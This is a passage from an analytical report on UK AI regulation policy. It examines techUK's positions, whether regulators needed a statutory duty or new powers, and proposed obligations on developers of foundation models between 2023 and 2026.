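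The submission also described a risk of slow regulation that techUK had not raised in its 2023 statements. If approval takes too long, overstretched clinicians may turn to general-purpose chatbots that nobody has assessed for medical use, a practice techUK called "Shadow AI". An understaffed regulator could therefore leave patients less safe even if it examined every application thoroughly.

This evidence comes from companies that want quicker approvals, and techUK gave no staffing figures, so it does not show whether the MHRA ever reached 7.5 full-time posts. However, techUK still considered the agency's capacity a condition of successful reform nearly two years after it had called three members of staff too few.

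## Whether regulators needed new legal duties and powers

Even a regulator with enough money and specialists can do only what the law allows. In 2023 there were three proposals for changing the law, and each could be supported without the others. Parliament could legally require regulators to consider the five principles. It could give some regulators new powers, such as the power to demand a company's test results. It could also impose binding obligations on the companies that develop the most capable models.

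The text of techUK's response was not available, so its answer to each proposal is unknown. In its consultation, the government asked whether a legal duty on regulators would strengthen their mandates while keeping the approach flexible, and whether another statutory measure would work better. On the day the white paper came out, techUK reported that the principles would start without statutory force and that legislation might follow, but did not say whether it wanted legislation. Neither techUK's five requests of 30 May nor Holden's priorities in November included a new duty or powers. Their absence is weak evidence that techUK opposed them, because both lists were about what ministers could do quickly.

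### How the duty would have worked

DSIT expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, when Parliament had time. Regulators would then have had to show that they had taken the principles into account, but could still have decided that a principle required no action in their field. For example, an energy regulator considering software that schedules repairs to power lines could have met the duty on two principles by asking for evidence that the software was reliable and deciding that redress needed nothing new, because customers could already complain about power cuts.

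The Equality Act 2010 already requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, among other aims. Courts ask whether the body considered the matter seriously and with an open mind, and leave the decision largely to the body. If they read an AI duty the same way, a campaign group could challenge a regulator that had ignored AI, but it probably could not force the regulator to write a particular rule.

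The duty would have applied to regulators, not companies. It would not have given regulators any power to investigate or fine, or given people harmed by AI a new route to compensation. Regulators would still have had to use their judgement when the principles conflicted. For example, DSIT said it may be difficult to check an algorithm for fairness without sensitive personal data about the people it affects.

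The main practical benefit of a duty to consider the principles would have been to give regulators permission to do so. Some had told DSIT that they lacked a statutory basis for it. A regulator may hesitate to spend money on AI transparency if that is not among the aims listed in its Act. A duty would have removed that doubt and given busy regulators a reason to deal with AI sooner.

DSIT wanted to wait before placing a duty on regulators, arguing that rigid requirements on businesses could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. That is an odd reason to postpone a duty on regulators, although they might have passed some of the burden on to businesses. DSIT also cited Sir Patrick Vallance's review of regulation, which had warned against rushing, and wanted time to consider exemptions for regulators in areas such as national security.

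The better argument for delaying the legal duty was that officials could first gather evidence by watching how regulators applied the principles. DSIT would drop the duty if regulators managed without it. But DSIT already knew that some regulators doubted their legal authority, and a trial without legislation could not help them.

### Too much law or too little

The CBI opposed the duty, though techUK's contribution to its views does not show that techUK agreed.

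UK Finance (2023) wanted the government to consider any duty carefully in light of each regulator's existing statutory duties and role. It also wanted the final policy to make clear that regulators could rely on their existing rules, with short AI-specific additions where necessary. It did not think they should have to produce "a full 'AI overlay'" where existing regulation already dealt with the risk. This concern is reasonable in finance, where firms already have detailed rules to follow, but less relevant to a regulator that has no suitable rules to rely on.

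Academics at the UKRI TAS Hub, the research programme that had held a workshop with regulators, agreed that a duty would strengthen regulators' mandates. They feared a duty might also make it harder for regulators to adapt as AI changed, and wanted any duty to allow for differences between sectors. DSIT's version left regulators so much discretion that the risk of making them less adaptable seems fairly small.

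The Publishers Association (2023) thought a duty would help but would not be enough. It said regulators would also need more powers, expertise and resources to enforce the principles, or else the UK might need a cross-sector regulator or new legislation to keep the principles consistent. Charlesworth and colleagues also thought the minimal legislation proposed would not equip regulators for enforcement.

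Birtwistle's criticism was the most specific. At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's October hearing, transcribed in *Large language models* (2023), he called the duty "very minimalistic" and said some regulators privately doubted it would affect their decisions. He suggested requiring regulators to report to Parliament, with objectives or measurements to show whether they were putting the principles into practice. A regulator could decide that a principle needed no action, but it would have to defend that decision in public.

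According to Big Innovation Centre, David Leslie told the parliamentary group's June meeting that the white paper treated all five principles alike although their legal foundations differ. Regulators can use the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act as a basis for work on fairness, and many statutes deal with safety. He saw no comparable basis for transparency, accountability or redress. A duty would therefore have helped regulators least with the principles that lacked this basis. They would have had to consider transparency, for example, without gaining any power to require it. Walker, speaking for techUK, also said that some of the principles were well defined in law and others were not. He proposed talking to regulators about putting them into practice.

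The duty might have changed little for the ICO. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that the ICO thought the five principles closely matched those already in data protection law. The ICO was more concerned about who would write the guidance. It insisted that regulators should do this, and asked the government to clarify its own role.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the government's summary of all the responses emphasised general support for the principles-based approach. Respondents also broadly agreed that the five principles would address the main risks. But respondents could support the principles and hold almost any view of the duty, as the CBI and the Publishers Association showed.

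### Powers and the gaps between them

Holden gave techUK's clearest public view on regulators' powers in October 2023. After consulting members, she told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that many regulators already had the powers they needed to oversee large language models, though perhaps not the capacity. She quoted the ICO's statement that existing laws protecting people's rights applied to generative AI, and pointed to the work of the ICO and the CMA.

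She accepted that regulators might need more powers, but wanted the central review of risks to come first, partly to establish how far existing regulation already covered those risks. She thought the Frontier AI Taskforce could play a significant part in the review if it had more resources.

Birtwistle replied that Holden's point was true of "perhaps five or six regulators", mostly digital ones, but that dozens of others lacked such powers. He said that even Ofcom was really half a dozen regulators in one body, with different powers in each field. He and Holden may have disagreed less than it seemed, since her examples came from the group that he also thought well equipped.

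Ostmann explained that only some regulators can make binding rules. Some have limited powers to obtain information, so they may depend on what a company chooses to give them. Others have to go to court to enforce their decisions, which prevents them from acting quickly. In July, Birtwistle had made a similar point in the House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee's *Regulating after Brexit* (2023), where he saw a case for giving regulators a common set of AI powers.

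DSIT expected to find gaps, and regulators would work with the government to identify remedies, which might include a wider remit or a new law. Its example was self-driving vehicles, because road safety law relies on licensing human drivers, which does not work when software is driving. Regulators could not solve that problem by themselves, and Parliament dealt with it in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. However, this gap was unusually easy to see, and the government was keen for self-driving vehicles to come into use.

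Recruitment is a harder case. In the white paper, DSIT imagined a company called Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and might discriminate against some of them. DSIT expected the equality regulator, the ICO and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate to write joint guidance. That would help a recruitment agency, but the inspectorate covers only agencies. An employer that used the same software to fill its own vacancies would answer to the other two regulators, and only on discrimination and personal data. Birtwistle had pointed out this gap in recruitment. Fran Bennett, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the parliamentary group that equality law might offer some recourse but was not specific to the field.

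Holden's review made sense for new risks from language models. The lack of a recruitment regulator was an older problem that the government did not need a review to identify.

### What Ross told MPs about new law

At the July hearing, Ross spoke more openly about other legislation than about AI regulation, and his comments show that techUK did not oppose legal protections in general.

When consulting on its data protection bill, the government had asked whether to remove people's right to have an automated decision reviewed. Ross said the industry had advised against it. He argued that without redress, people would lose faith in AI systems and organisations would not use them, leaving techUK's members with fewer customers. That bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, allows organisations to automate more decisions but requires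 them to let people contest significant ones and obtain human intervention.

Ross also discussed a bill giving the CMA's digital markets unit broad powers over the largest technology companies. He wanted the unit to report to Parliament, as Ofcom had to when it was set up in 2003, first on its plans and then every year on its performance. He meant this to keep a powerful regulator in check. Birtwistle proposed much the same for AI three months later, but wanted Parliament to push hesitant regulators into acting.

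Ross cited the Online Safety Bill as an example of how slowly new law can take effect. He told MPs that Ofcom would have to produce about 40 pieces of guidance and that the regime would probably not start until 2025. An AI Act could also be slow to take effect, which supports techUK's preference for starting with existing law. The potential delay is also a reason to begin drafting early if a new law is likely to be necessary.

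### Obligations on model developers

Walker's appearance before the parliamentary group in June 2023 is the best evidence that techUK was open to stronger rules for developers. He said everybody kept asking whether there was a role for "more fundamental harder regulation" to deal with the challenges of foundation models. He thought the white paper was "behind the debate already" on this and would need a good deal of revision. He did not call for a law, even in his five requests to ministers that day. His remarks do not show what techUK wrote in its response, but they give some reason to doubt that it thought the white paper sufficient.

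DSIT argued against special rules for developers. It said that risk depends on how AI is used, so a rule for every foundation model might burden harmless products as well as dangerous ones.

But a regulator that looks only at use may not be able to get the information it needs, as with the lender's chatbot. Birtwistle gave MPs the example of the equality regulator, which could ask whether a public body had met its legal duty but could not examine the company that supplied the software. Ostmann pointed out that firms using a model can have the same problem. Many use it through an API, which lets them send requests and receive answers without seeing how the model works. Requiring developers to share information could therefore also help the firms that use their models.

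Ostmann mentioned a proposal for developers to register large language models in a central database, possibly run by the government, and to report the models' capabilities and any incidents. Holden agreed that registries were important but did not say whether registration should be compulsory. A voluntary register would be easier to set up, but the companies that most needed watching could stay off it.

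Leslie wanted more legal control over large companies whose data, computing power and software others depend on. He also cited a national survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 62% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The survey shows public support for legislation, though not for any particular rule about developers.

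Birtwistle expected the November 2023 AI summit to produce voluntary commitments, which he thought should in time become the basis of a legal framework. He told the Lords that even if the government published a bill the next day, it might take months or years to come into force, so he wanted detailed commitments from companies in the meantime.

### From the February 2024 decision to late 2026

In February 2024 the government decided to keep the five principles non-statutory and place no new duty on individual regulators, as the CBI had wanted. However, ministers now accepted much of the argument about gaps for highly capable general-purpose models. According to techUK's summary of the decision, these models were the least understood and the most exposed to gaps in regulation. The government would explore binding measures, such as transparency requirements and testing before release, and promised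 an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year.

techUK's chief executive welcomed the overall approach and asked the government to identify gaps in the regulatory system. He did not comment on the possible binding measures. PoliticsHome recalled that MPs had warned of the government "sleepwalking" into danger without rapid regulation.

The July 2024 general election came before the promised update. Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the government said in the King's Speech that month that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Labour's promise took up the proposal about developers, but did not include a duty on regulators to consider the five principles or new powers for regulators in other fields. The speech listed no AI bill, and the government had not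 introduced one by the end of 2025.

In November 2024, peers debated the Lords committee's report on language models (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Vallance, whose review DSIT had cited as a reason not to rush, was by then a Labour minister and replied for the government. In 2023 and again in 2025, Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill in the Lords to create an AI Authority. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

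techUK's position on Labour's plan is uncertain. Walker's comments and its reaction to the February 2024 decision both came before the plan, and its 2026 submission to the medicines regulator was about healthcare. They suggest that techUK might have accepted narrow rules for the most capable models, but not what it thought those rules should contain.

At the end of 2025 the UK had no general AI Act, and regulators had no statutory duty to consider the five principles. They relied on existing law, including equality, consumer and data protection law, and on the rules for their own sectors. The government's statement to the Lords in June 2026 and the July reorganisation under Burnham do not settle whether ministers still plan a bill, and any change in the law by December 2026 is unconfirmed.
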